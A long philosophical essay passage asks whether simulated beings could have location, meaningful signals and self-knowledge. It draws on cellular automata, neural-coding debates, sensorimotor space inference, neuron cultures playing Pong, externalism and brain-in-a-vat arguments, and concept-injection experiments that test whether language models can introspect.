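Some simulated things have to maintain themselves, at least in terms of their own world. In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) work with Lenia, a grid of cells that all change according to the same local rules. No cell starts out as part of a body or a sense organ. The researchers used machine learning to search for rules and starting patterns that would produce compact shapes able to travel through a field of obstacles. The shapes they found move, react to what they hit, and hold together even after some kinds of damage that weren't part of the search. A shape that fails to maintain itself disintegrates without the program needing an instruction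 to delete it.

This weakens the claim that nothing in a simulation can be precarious, though it gives no evidence that the shapes feel anything. An enactivist can still object that the computer runs equally well whether or not a shape survives, so no *material* thing is maintaining itself. The functionalist can reply that living cells don't maintain the laws of physics either, and that the computer provides the shapes with their laws. The definition of self-producing systems in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* doesn't settle this. Such systems must form a distinct unity "in the domain in which they exist", which could be a computed grid, but the same account describes the process as material self-production. *The Morphospace of Consciousness* (Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues, 2017) allows for virtual embodiment and includes "simulated consciousness" among its four types, but this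 classification doesn't show that simulated consciousness can exist. The functionalist seems right that the enactive definition of a body doesn't exclude a simulated one, but whether consciousness needs material self-production is as unsettled as whether it needs the brain's electrical rhythms.

### What "here" would need

Suppose the inhabitant is conscious and thinks "It's raining here." For "here" to mean place 3, its body must have a position in the ring. Its input has to come from that place; a number labelled "position" in the program isn't enough. If W responded to the rain at place 3 while the light sensor measured the brightness at place 7, the inhabitant's location would be unclear, regardless of the label.

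Its actions must also change its input. If we played the inhabitant a recording of an earlier walk, it would get the right numbers in the right order, but trying to turn round would make no difference. It would be in the position of the person watching the film, or of someone on a ride who can't steer. When its own steps decide what it senses next, place 3 becomes somewhere it can leave and come back to. (Acting may also help its signals to acquire meaning, but what matters for "here" is that its point of view moves when it does.)

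Finally, the inhabitant must have something at stake. We could give it a store of eight units of energy, which the lamp at place 4 refills, and have the program erase it when the energy runs out. Each step uses one unit, and the rain removes one more. If the inhabitant walks forward round the ring from the lamp, it reaches place 3 after seven steps with one unit left. The rain removes that unit, and the inhabitant is erased one step short of the lamp. It would have survived if it had turned back at place 7. The rain is now bad for the inhabitant, and being at place 3 matters in a way that seeing place 3 on a map does not.

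An enactivist would probably not be satisfied, because the programmers attached the erasure to a counter and could remove it without changing anything else about the inhabitant. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* (2026) describes research on limits that come from a pattern's own organization. Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. A glider, a small pattern that moves across the grid, lasts only while the surrounding cells let the rules keep rebuilding it. To give the inhabitant this kind of stake, we would have to redesign it so that its own activity kept renewing the cells it was made of and too much rain interrupted that renewal.

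A position and control over its input might be enough for the inhabitant to feel that it was at place 3, even with nothing at stake. Experiments with headsets can't easily test this, because even when nothing in the virtual scene can harm a participant, she still has a living body that she has spent her whole life protecting.

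## How could a system's signals come to mean something to the system itself?

We know what the inhabitant's signals stand for because we wrote the program and can see the rain number at place 3 as well as W, and the lamp as well as the brightness that reaches the light sensor. The inhabitant gets only a 0 or a 1 on one line and a number from 0 to 4 on another, with no label on either line.

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette (2018) argues that talk of neural codes obscures the difference between what a signal means to a scientist and what it means to the brain. Suppose a scientist shows a cat bars at different angles while she records from a cell in its visual cortex. The cell fires fastest when the bar is vertical, so she concludes that it encodes the bar's angle. She can match spikes to angles because she sees both, but the cat's brain has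 only the spikes. Brette argues that a code carries information only by reference to things whose meaning is already known, so it can't explain how a brain comes to know about bars.

Brette gives another example in *Neural coding* (2019), his response to commentaries on his article. Many sensory neurons adapt, firing less and less while a stimulus stays the same. Some researchers explain this as a way of transmitting more information about the stimulus. Brette objects that adaptation adds information only for someone who knows how the code is changing. Suppose the inhabitant's rain signal faded after a few ticks of steady rain. We could allow for the fading because we can check the rain number, but to the inhabitant a faded signal might equally mean that the rain had eased.

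Adding a part that reads the signal wouldn't help. If another cell, V, switches on whenever W is on, V is one more signal without a label. Two of the commentators, Robert Mirski and Mark Bickhard, call the belief that such codes could explain representation *encodingism*. An encoding needs an interpreter who already knows the signal, what it stands for, and how the two correspond, and that knowledge is what we wanted to explain.

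### What the commentators replied

De-Wit and colleagues agree that neuroscientists pay too much attention to what an experimenter can decode from neural activity, and they want to ask what the brain itself could decode. Brette answers that a decoder turns a signal back into the original message, whereas a brain doesn't turn its spikes back into bars or lamps. He is right about the word "decode", but we can still ask what later parts of the system respond to without supposing that they translate anything. If the rain signal changes and no later part responds to the change, the signal can't matter to the inhabitant.

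Gallistel's reply is harder to answer. An animal that navigates by the sun has to keep it at an angle that changes during the day. To fly due south, on a compass bearing of 180 degrees, the animal has to keep the sun 60 degrees to its left when the sun is at 120 degrees, but only 30 degrees to its left when the sun has moved to 150. Gallistel concludes that the animal's brain must subtract one angle from the other, and therefore encodes them. Brette replies that the evidence is all about behaviour, so it shows only that the animal acts *as if* it subtracted. That is fair, since different mechanisms could produce the same flight. Still, an animal couldn't correct for the sun's movement unless something inside it changed along with the sun's position or the time of day.

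Brette can accept this. In one of his examples, a cat hears a click lasting a tenth of a millisecond and then turns its eyes towards the source. The click ends before the cat moves, so the cat can't be using continuing sound to guide the movement. He agrees that behaviour like this depends on representation in some sense, but denies that the representation is a message that one part of the brain writes and another part reads.

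Paul Cisek suggests that spikes direct an animal's interactions with its surroundings, so they have to correspond to aspects of the world and also to the animal's needs and its ways of meeting them. He calls such activity a *pragmatic representation*. W can make the inhabitant turn round without any part of the program reading it as a sign of rain, so the regress of readers never starts.

Barack and Jaegle defend codes differently. They point out that a loop between brain and environment can consist of one-way links, each of which encodes something. Brette replies with three gears, each of which meshes with the other two. Any two of them would turn, but the three together lock. The example shows that we need to know how the parts are arranged as well as how each pair behaves. Barack and Jaegle needn't deny that, since we can work out that the gears will lock from knowing which ones touch.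 But it does suggest that we should look for the meaning of a signal in the whole loop from input to action and back. (Lehky and Sereno look for it in relations among the responses of groups of neurons, a proposal that needs separate treatment.)

In a commentary, Reeke (2019) rejects codes, arguing that an algorithm computes its output without reference to what the signals mean, and that brains contain no algorithms, only operations on meaningful signals. This argument would affect any simulated being. The ring world's inhabitant is nothing but computation, so on this view its signals could never mean anything to it. But a neuron also responds to the chemicals that reach it regardless of what the spikes that released them are about. If spikes can get their meaning from their part in a larger loop, we need a further reason to think that the numbers in a computer's memory can't.

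### Learning what a step will do

Stevan Harnad, another of the commentators, described a related difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. The learner could look up entry after entry without ever finding out what any of them meant. Harnad proposed connecting some elementary symbols to the ability to pick things out through the senses. A creature that can recognise horses and stripes could then learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes". This solves the dictionary problem, but Brette's problem remains for the senses. The pattern that a horse produces on the retina is one more unlabelled signal to the brain, so we still need to know what makes it a sign of something outside.

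Brette proposes that perceptual systems build information from relations between their signals and their actions. He compares this to how scientists build knowledge, and it resembles the psychologist James Gibson's idea that perceptual information consists in lawful relations within the flow of sensation. The system can learn how its input changes when it acts, without knowing at the start what a signal stands for.

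In the ring world, an inhabitant that walks forward from place 1 receives the brightnesses 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, with the rain signal on at the third of them. At places 2 and 6 its input is the same, a brightness of 2 and no rain. But a step forward from place 2 brings a brightness of 3 and rain, while one from place 6 brings a brightness of 1 and no rain. The inhabitant can therefore find out which of the two places it is at by taking a step, without needing a label. With enough practice, it could also learn without labels that each of its two commands undoes the other, that eight steps the same way bring the old input back, and that the rain signal comes on one step before the brightest place.

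It also lets the inhabitant be wrong by its own standards. In Bickhard's theory, *interactivism*, to represent something is to anticipate how an interaction with it would go. Suppose that when W is on, the inhabitant expects a brightness of 4 after one step forward. If a fault switches W on at place 6, the step brings a brightness of 1 and the expectation fails. The inhabitant can then register that something has gone wrong without anyone outside comparing W with the rain number. But it can't tell from the failure what went wrong, since W might have misfired or somebody might have moved the lamp.

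The commands for taking steps are unlabelled signals too, but they don't need anyone to interpret them. A command moves the inhabitant whether or not the inhabitant knows what it does, so the inhabitant can start by treating it as "whatever this does" and learn what that is from its input.

The learner may not need to act at all. A second program given a recording of the inhabitant's commands and inputs could discover the same relations. Choosing its own steps mainly helps a learner discover them more reliably. If the lamp sometimes moved by itself, a learner that varied its steps at random could separate the changes it caused from those that would have happened anyway.

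Acting also gives the inhabitant a use for what it has learned. If it has the energy store described earlier, it can learn to turn back at place 7, while it can still reach the lamp. The drop in brightness to 1 then affects what the inhabitant does and how long it lasts. This gives the drop a modest kind of meaning for the inhabitant that doesn't come from the programmers' labels.

### Counting dimensions from unlabelled signals

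In *Is there something out there?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) gave a simulated organism arbitrary input and output connections and showed how its brain could deduce the number of independent ways a rigid object can move in the space around it. That number is one on a circle and six in ordinary space, where an object can slide in three directions and turn about three axes.

The method relies on sensory changes that an observer can cancel by moving. *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, the Neurorobotics Project's documentation of a later implementation, gives the example of an object that moves a metre away and looks smaller. The observer can restore the old view by walking a metre forward. If the object turned from red to green instead, walking would not restore the view.

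The organism first sets aside the signals that stay the same when only the environment changes, such as those from its own joints. It then measures how many independent directions of change there are among the remaining signals under three conditions:

- p is the number when only the body moves.
- e is the number when only the environment changes.
- b is the number when both change.

The number of independent changes that the organism can compensate for is then

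d = p + e − b.

We could count people who speak both French and German the same way, by adding the French speakers to the German speakers and subtracting everyone who speaks at least one language. Here the overlap consists of the changes in input that both the body and the environment can produce.

To apply the formula, we need a smooth version of the ring world, where the inhabitant can stand anywhere on the circle and the lamp and a rain shower slide round the circle together. The shower can also get heavier or lighter. The inhabitant receives one number for brightness and one for rain. Suppose a small step forward from its current position raises the brightness by 2 and the rain by 1, written (2, 1).

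If only the inhabitant moves, every small change in its input is a multiple of (2, 1), so p = 1. If only the surroundings change, the lamp and shower can slide towards the inhabitant, which also gives (2, 1), or the shower can get heavier, which gives (0, 1). These are independent directions, so e = 2. If everything changes at once, the result is still some mixture of (2, 1) and (0, 1), so b = 2. The formula gives

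d = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1,

which is the right answer for a circle. When the lamp and shower slide away, the inhabitant can restore both numbers by following them. When the rain gets heavier, a step back could restore the rain number, but it would also lower the brightness. So the inhabitant can separate position from weather without a label for either.

Crossing the wires could make one line carry the brightness plus twice the rain, and the other carry three times the brightness minus the rain. The change (2, 1) would then become (4, 5), and (0, 1) would become (2, −1). The inhabitant would receive different numbers, but there would still be two independent directions and the three counts would be the same. Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*. Some joint changes in body and surroundings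 leave the input unchanged, and they do so under every encoding that preserves the same information. For example, the ring world's light sensor receives equal brightness one step before the lamp and one step after it, whatever number encodes that brightness.

They then tested the approach on the head of a virtual rat, surrounded by nine light sources. The head had two ears, eight whiskers, and two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each. The researchers mixed the 90 sensory signals at random into 300 inputs. The algorithm controlled the head through 300 outputs, which they mixed at random into 16 control parameters: six for the head's position and orientation, and five for each eye. The algorithm had no information about which signals came from an eye or which outputs moved one.

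The algorithm found p = 14, because the pupil and eyelids of each eye both regulate how much light gets in and so count as one parameter. It found e = 27, three for each of the nine lights, and b = 35. So d was 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, as it should be in three-dimensional space. The algorithm also found commands that produced the six movements. These commands moved the rat's head rigidly, while random commands moved its head, eyes and eyelids without coordination.

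This is an impressive result from unlabeled signals, but the method counts any change the organism can compensate for, whether or not it is spatial. Suppose the inhabitant gets an umbrella that it can open by degrees. Opening it a little changes the input by (0, −1), which cancels heavier rain. Now p = 2, e = 2 and b = 2, so d = 2, although the ring still has only one dimension. The Neurorobotics Project gives a similar example, in which someone half closes their eyes when a light becomes twice as bright. The virtual rat avoided this problem because its lights moved but didn't change in brightness.

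The organism also has to know when its surroundings are still. Philipona and colleagues kept the environment fixed while the rat moved, then kept the motor commands fixed while the environment changed. The inhabitant can hold its own commands fixed, but it can't keep the lamp still. It could take a step, go back, and check whether the old input returned. If the input reliably returned, the inhabitant would have some evidence that nothing else had moved.

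Finally, the count describes small changes around one position, so it is the same for a circle and an endless line. To discover that its world was a circle, the inhabitant would have to keep walking and notice that its input repeated, and even then it couldn't be sure of the circle's size. The count also doesn't determine what kind of dimension the inhabitant has found. In the flat world of sounds described earlier, the method could count pitch as a dimension just as it could left and right.

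### Neurons that played Pong

The virtual rat's algorithm was designed for its task. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, Kagan and colleagues (2022) tested whether living neurons would learn from a simulation without being designed for the task. They grew cortical neurons on a chip with thousands of electrodes, taking some cells from mouse embryos and producing others from human stem cells. They then made each culture a very simple connected system by linking it to a simplified version of *Pong*, a game in which a paddle must intercept a moving ball.

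Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. Which electrode was used showed where the ball was along the paddle's line of movement, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached. The computer recorded activity in other areas of the culture and used it to move the paddle up or down.

When the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a brief, regular burst of pulses. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable pulses before the next rally. The researchers based this feedback on the *free energy principle*, which holds that living systems act in ways that make their input more predictable. If the theory is right, a culture should change its activity to avoid the unpredictable pulses, which it can do by hitting the ball.

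In 239 of the study's 399 sessions, living cultures played with information about the ball. For comparison, the researchers also ran sessions with cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the game, chips with no cells, and random noise in place of neural activity. In the cultures that received information, the average number of hits per rally was higher during the rest of a 20-minute session than during the first five minutes. The comparison groups showed no such increase. The improvement was small, and the cultures remained poor players.

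Further experiments varied the feedback. In one condition, silence replaced both kinds of feedback. In another, the ball bounced back after a miss and the game went on. Cultures in these conditions still received information about the ball but didn't improve in the same way, so the consequences of hitting and missing seem to matter. It is less certain that predictability was the reason, because the pulses after a miss were also stronger and lasted much longer than the burst after a hit, and a culture might respond to those differences.

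Even if the cultures learned, that wouldn't show that the pulses came to represent the ball's position for them. Feedback could improve a culture's play slightly by pushing its activity into a pattern that happened to suit the game. Swapping the electrodes mid-session could provide stronger evidence. If play got worse and then recovered, the culture would have to be relying on which electrode was active and relearning how to respond to each one.

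The word "sentience" in the title caused a dispute. Kagan and colleagues used it to mean responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Balci and colleagues objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), and Kagan and colleagues defended their usage in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023). The experimental results don't depend on the word. But most readers take sentience to mean that a creature can feel something, and longer rallies are not evidence of that. Kagan and colleagues' definition also seems to include a program that learned to play *Pong*.

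In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad and colleagues (2025) compared the cultures with such programs. They found that the connections in the cultures' activity changed during play. The cultures also did better than three standard learning algorithms trained on a simplified *Pong*, when the algorithms were limited to about as much experience as the cultures could get in real time. This supports the claim that the cultures adapt quickly, but the algorithms usually train on far more games, and speed of learning doesn't show what the signals mean to the learner.

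### What such learning can reach inside a simulation

The virtual rat was a Matlab program, run on a computer whose memory addresses form a single long list. The rat's algorithm found six ways of moving, which Philipona and colleagues explain as reflecting the Euclidean space in the equations of the simulated world. The order of the memory addresses did not affect the result, because the rat's input depended on the positions of its head and the lights in those equations.

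The same goes for the inhabitant of the ring world. If the host computer moves the rain numbers to another part of its memory, or runs at half the speed, each step still brings the same change in brightness and rain. The inhabitant can't learn about a difference that never affects the results of its actions. It could learn about the host only if the host disturbed the simulated world, for example if the rain stopped whenever the chip got too hot. Even then, the inhabitant would discover only that its rain was unreliable and would have to guess the cause.

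This gives some support to the view that the inhabitant's word "rain" refers to the rain variable and not to the charge in a particular cell, since the inhabitant's expectations concern whatever plays the variable's role. But such learning can't establish that the variable is *rain*. A second team that interpreted the numbers as a radio in room 3 and a cat in room 4 would predict the same inputs after the same steps. The inhabitant learns only that something one step before the brightest place drains its energy.

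Learning what a signal goes with also doesn't require any feeling. Harnad objects that perception, strictly speaking, is conscious, and that it is hard to explain how and why organisms feel rather than just do things. Brette accepts the point and says that by "perception" he meant only tasks such as finding where a sound comes from.

Brette also thinks that conscious experience is an activity, and he argues for this with an example from the television series *Bewitched*, in which Samantha can freeze everyone else by twitching her nose. If the state of the brain at a moment fixed an experience, the frozen people would keep having the same experience until she released them. Brette thinks they would experience nothing, and he cites their behaviour afterwards as evidence. On his view, if the host computer paused overnight with W on, the inhabitant wouldn't feel a night of rain. He may be right,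 but the behaviour is poor evidence, because a frozen brain couldn't form a memory of the interval whether or not it felt anything.

The virtual rat's algorithm found the structure of the space around it by comparing lists of numbers. We have no more reason to think that the algorithm felt surrounded by space than to think that any other linear algebra program does.

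## Could it know by reflection what its own states are about?

An inhabitant that turns back at place 7 and reaches the lamp alive is using its signals well, but it needn't know what they represent, or even that it has any. A state like W can *have* a content, such as that it is raining here, and the inhabitant can *use* W by turning round whenever it switches on. To *know* what W is about, the inhabitant would also need a true and justified belief about W itself, or about the thought that W prompts. People sometimes use a state that has a content without knowing what it is about, as when someone acts on a resentment for years without realising that she has it.

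Usually, though, we seem to know our own thoughts without effort. Someone who thinks "If she says that one more time, I'm leaving" knows at once that she thought this, without having to observe her own behavior. The example comes from Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), which argues that then-current philosophical theories of content leave this everyday knowledge unexplained. Boghossian regards the problem as a paradox that he can't resolve, but he doesn't conclude that we are ignorant of our own minds.

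### What looking inward leaves out

Boghossian says that if we know our own thoughts, we must know them by inference, by some kind of inner observation, or without any evidence.

Inference can't be the inhabitant's only way of knowing what it believes. If it could be justified in thinking that it believes it is raining only by inferring this from another of its beliefs, it would first have to know that it had that other belief. Knowing that would take a further inference, and so on without end.

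Inner observation has a different problem, which Boghossian illustrates with coins. We can see what a dime is worth because its value is stamped on it. But in a country where all coins had the same size, metal and design, and a coin's value depended on which mint made it, nobody could tell what a coin was worth by looking at it. If externalism is true, thoughts are like these coins. The inhabitant's copy in the cart has the same inner states and also thinks "It's raining", but its word refers to water from the clouds. Neither of them could tell by inspecting W, however closely, which kind of rain it was thinking about.

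One reply is that we can know something without knowing everything that makes it so. We can see that a coin is round without knowing how its molecules are arranged, and we can know that it is a dime without ruling out every possible forgery. Boghossian agrees, but he adds that if the town is full of forged dimes, we have to rule them out to know that a coin is a dime, even if nobody has told us about them. So he needs a case in which having a twin's thought is a real possibility.

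Internalists face the same problem. Most think a thought's content depends on its causal role, meaning what brings it about and what it leads to. Boghossian points out that we can't observe a causal role at a glance. To learn what usually switches W on, the inhabitant would have to investigate by walking round the ring and keeping track of what happened, but knowing something by reflection isn't supposed to require investigation.

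### Burge's reply

In 1988 the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that self-knowledge is not a kind of observation. Nobody can make the judgement "I am thinking, with this very thought, that it is raining" without thinking that it is raining, so making the judgement makes it true. Because the judgement contains the thought, whatever gives the thought its content gives the judgement the same content, and "raining" refers to the same thing in both.

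This works for both the inhabitant and its copy. Each can judge, without investigating its surroundings, that it is thinking that it is raining. Each is right, although they are thinking about different things.

They know very little in this way. Boghossian compares such judgements to "I am here now", which is true whenever anybody thinks it. A lost hiker can be certain that she is here, but this won't help her find her way home. The inhabitant can likewise be certain that it is thinking about rain, without being able to tell whether the rain is water or a variable in a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) explains that telling a thought apart from its twin would take *comparative* knowledge of content, and that many philosophers who side with Burge accept that reflection doesn't provide it.

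Boghossian also objects that few judgements are self-verifying. Judging "I fear that it will rain" doesn't make anyone afraid. Judging "A moment ago I was thinking about rain" doesn't guarantee that the earlier thought occurred, yet this is the kind of thing we most want to know about ourselves. He adds that people get better at describing their inner lives, and do it better when they pay attention, which would be strange if self-knowledge rested on no evidence.

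### Moved to the ring world overnight

Boghossian's example of a live possibility is a person who is secretly moved back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth, staying in each place long enough for her words to change meaning. A move into a simulation raises the same questions.

Suppose Ruth has lived on Earth for forty years. One night, engineers move her sleeping brain to a vat and connect it to a version of the ring world detailed enough to pass for her neighbourhood. The next morning she stands at place 3 and thinks "It's raining."

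According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism*, externalists would normally say that the words of someone in Ruth's position keep their old reference for at least the first few days. Her thought "It's raining" is then about water, and it is false because no water is falling. But most externalists also think that after people have spent long enough in a new place, their words come to refer to what they find there. Twenty years later, Ruth's word "rain" would refer to the rain of the ring world, and "It's raining" would be true at place 3. At some point during those years, a thought she has had thousands of times would have stopped being false without her learning anything.

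It is hard to say when this happens. The philosopher Jane Heal, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, notes that someone who has just moved would explain her word by pointing to things from both places. In her first week, Ruth might say that rain is what flooded her cellar last spring and also what is running down her neck now. Heal suggests that the switch is complete once the speaker uses remembered samples from the new place as her standard for applying the word. That could take months or years, and it may not happen on any particular day.

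Old memories complicate matters further. Sanford Goldberg proposes that we should normally interpret people's words by their present surroundings, but that there can be exceptions, such as when someone means to report a particular event from before the move. If Ruth says that rain ruined her sister's wedding, she may still be talking about water, even if she means the ring world's rain when she complains about the weather a minute later.

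Ruth's case also differs from Twin Earth in that water and its twin are both liquids, whereas the ring world's rain isn't a liquid in our sense. Some externalists hold that a word for a natural kind refers to nothing if speakers are wrong to assume that the things they apply it to share a hidden structure. Putnam, by contrast, argued that if cats turned out to be automata, they would still be what we call cats. By the same reasoning, "rain" could come to refer to the ring world's rain even though Ruth still believes it is made of drops. This seems the better view, since she has used the word for decades in deciding whether to take an umbrella.

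On either view, Ruth wouldn't notice the change. In the encyclopedia's everyday example, the salad green that Americans call "chicory" is called "endive" in Britain, and vice versa. If an American who can't tell the two greens apart settles in London, her word "chicory" may come to refer to a different plant without her noticing.

The change could affect Ruth's reasoning too. Suppose she thinks, "Rain filled the reservoir where I learned to swim. Rain is falling here. So the stuff falling here is the stuff that filled that reservoir." If "rain" refers to water in the first sentence and to the ring world's rain in the second, her argument is invalid, and she could not discover this by reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, some externalists prefer to say that a word in such an argument refers to the same thing throughout.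 That makes Ruth's argument valid, but her memory of the reservoir, which was accurate, becomes false.

### Did she ever know?

Boghossian uses such cases to argue that Burge's judgements aren't knowledge at all. Applied to Ruth, his argument goes like this:

1. If Ruth forgets nothing, she still knows later whatever she knew earlier.
2. Ruth has forgotten nothing.
3. Twenty years after the move, she doesn't know that on her last day on Earth she was thinking about water from the clouds.
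4. So she didn't know it on that day either.

Philosophers have attacked all three premises. Anthony Brueckner rejects the first, arguing that people can lose knowledge without forgetting. A driver may know that there is a barn nearby, then lose this knowledge by entering a district full of fake barns, although her memory is perfect. Being moved to another world might have a similar effect. Peter Ludlow once argued that memories take their content from the place where the person recalls them. On this view, Ruth's recalled thought would be about the ring world's rain, and she would have lost the old thought without forgetting it in the usual sense. Brueckner counts this as forgetting, which would make the second premise false.

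Burge rejects the third premise for cases in which the person's memory is working properly. He thinks memory can preserve a thought with its original content, so Ruth can still know what she was thinking on her last day on Earth. This seems the best of the replies. Ruth can't tell now whether she was thinking about water or about the ring world's rain, and she couldn't have told on the day itself. The third premise looks obvious because of her present inability. Boghossian's argument shows that she never had this comparative knowledge, and Burge doesn't need to claim that she did.

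Ruth is worse off if somebody tells her about the move but not its date. Goldberg argues that a person who recognises two live interpretations of her own words, and has no way to decide between them, doesn't know what she is thinking. Ruth could still judge correctly that she was thinking about rain, but it would be odd to say that this settled which interpretation was right. She would have to ask the engineers for the date, and even then she would need a theory of reference to work out whether her word "rain" had changed its reference yet.

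### A proof that anyone can give

Putnam went further and used his claims about reference to argue that we can rule out having always been brains in vats. The encyclopedia gives a short version of the proof:

1. If I have always been a brain in a vat, my word "brain" does not refer to brains.
2. My word "brain" refers to brains.
3. So I have not always been a brain in a vat.

The first premise follows from the causal requirement on reference. Brueckner objected to the second, which looks trivial. He argued that someone who doesn't know whether she is in a vat doesn't know what her word "brain" refers to, so she can't use this premise without assuming what she wants to prove. David Christensen answered that the premise is true whether she speaks English or the language of a brain in a vat, and that she doesn't need to know which. *Semantic self-knowledge and the vat argument* (Thorpe 2018)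 also defends the proof against the charge that it begs the question.

But Christensen's answer works for everybody. Suppose a brain that has always been in a vat thinks the same three sentences, and that in its language "brain" refers to the parts of the program that cause its experiences of brains, and "vat" to the parts that cause its experiences of vats. Its second premise is then true, and so is its conclusion that it has not always been one of the program's brains in one of the program's vats. It is still a brain in a vat, as *we* use these words, but it can't express this fact.

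When a person on Earth gives the proof, her conclusion rules out the situation we have just described. The two speakers use the same words and follow the same steps, and neither can tell by reflecting on them which speaker she is. Thomas Nagel concluded from this that someone who accepts the proof can no longer worry that she is a brain in a vat, but she can worry that she lacks the concepts she would need to think the truth about herself. The brain in the vat would be right to worry about this. Gary Ebbs replies that externalists can't make sense of a truth so alien to us, since it would have to concern things we couldn't describe in terms of anything in space and time. This reply is not very reassuring, because the brain in the vat could say the same about what *it* calls space and time.

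The proof does not tell a simulated being whether it is in a computer simulation. Suppose its simulated brain is inside a simulated skull. Then "I have not always been a brain in a vat" is true both in its language and in ours, since there is no vat. The being could try replacing the first premise with "If I have always been in a computer simulation, my word 'computer' does not refer to computers." If Chalmers is right that "computer" probably refers to the same things whatever the speaker has encountered, this premise is false and the proof fails. If he is wrong, "computer" refers to the machines the being finds in its own world. The proof may then establish that none of those machines is running it, but it would not rule out a host computer outside that world.

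Ruth can prove that she hasn't *always* been a brain in a vat, but that doesn't rule out a recent move. Christensen thinks this possibility is as serious a sceptical problem as Putnam's original case. Others reply that we can rule it out because nobody has the technology. But Ruth would have said the same on the morning after the engineers moved her, and she would have been wrong.

In 1991 Michael McKinsey used similar reasoning against externalism itself. If the inhabitant can know by reflection that it is thinking about rain, and by philosophical argument that nobody can think about rain without some contact with rain, then it can conclude that rain exists without looking outside. Such easy knowledge of the world seems absurd. Many externalists reply that philosophical argument doesn't show that such contact is necessary. Burge, for example, suggested that someone on a planet without water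 could come to think about water by theorising about hydrogen and oxygen. Martin Davies and Crispin Wright argue instead that the reasoning can't give anyone a new reason to believe in rain, because only someone who already took the existence of rain for granted would accept the starting point. Even if the inhabitant could legitimately conclude that there was rain, it still wouldn't know what the rain was made of.

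### Asking a language model what is on its mind

All of this concerns what a thinker could know in principle, but since 2025 researchers have also tested whether language models can report on their own internal states. Simply asking a model is not enough, because it learns from human writing full of descriptions of inner life and can produce a convincing one without examining anything. To avoid this problem, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed a model's internal state and checked whether its answers changed to match. His employer, the AI company Anthropic, had announced the results in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025).

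A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey asked the model to talk about dust, recorded the activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during a different conversation. In that conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about.

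A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and wrote coherently. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it might have worked out what had happened by reading its own words. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 began to say that its mental state was normal, wrote the unrelated word "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported an injected thought.

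Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In 100 trials with no injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to detect one. The lack of false alarms matters because a model that always said yes would never miss an injection. Models not yet trained to be assistants gave many false alarms, and none did better overall than their false alarms would explain.

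An injection might also just make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also told the model to talk about a concept of its own choice if it detected nothing. This let it mention the injected concept without claiming to have detected it, but it still reported injections in 9 of 50 trials. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept.

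Another experiment tested whether the model consults its earlier states. Lindsey put the word "bread" into one of the model's replies, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before that reply, it tended to accept the word as intended. So its answer depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. Lindsey had chosen the word, however, so the model was wrong to accept it as intended, and access to a state doesn't guarantee being right about where the state came from.

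### What the replications found

Several studies repeated the experiment in 2026 with models whose weights anyone can download. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into Qwen-32B only while it processed the first turn of the conversation, so the injection had stopped before the question came. The study also looked at the probabilities that the model assigned to possible answers, which can reveal a weak signal that doesn't show in its actual answers, and found such signals in Qwen-32B and in a larger model, Llama-70B. Giving the models a document about introspection helped Qwen-32B, but Llama-70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% with no document to 37.9% with one that encouraged introspection. If a model had a stable ability to examine its own states, a document like this shouldn't affect its accuracy so much.

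*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) investigated whether models use the same mechanism to detect an injection and to name the concept. The researchers checked whether the injected concept had influenced the models' wrong guesses. They also tested for a tendency to say yes that appears only with questions about injected thoughts, which Lindsey's unrelated questions could have missed. The results varied greatly with the prompt's wording, but some evidence of introspection remained after these checks. As the title suggests, a model may be able to detect that something in it has changed without identifying what changed.

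*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reviews the earlier studies and raises another criticism. Models detect injections far more reliably than they name them, and in some experiments the injection itself makes them more likely to say yes. They also can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to the text they are reading. So they may be detecting that something is odd without detecting that the oddity is in their own state. Lindsey had some evidence against this, since his models could correctly copy out a sentence while also naming a concept he had injected as they read it. But that requires less than being able to tell, when something seems wrong, whether the cause is internal or external.

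Correct naming is harder to explain away as a bias towards yes, because there are so many words to choose from. But the explanation might still be shallow. The pattern for "dust" makes the model more likely to write "dust", so a model that had detected only some disturbance might answer yes and then produce the right word for that reason. Lindsey says he has not directly shown that the model represents its own state *as* a thought about dust.

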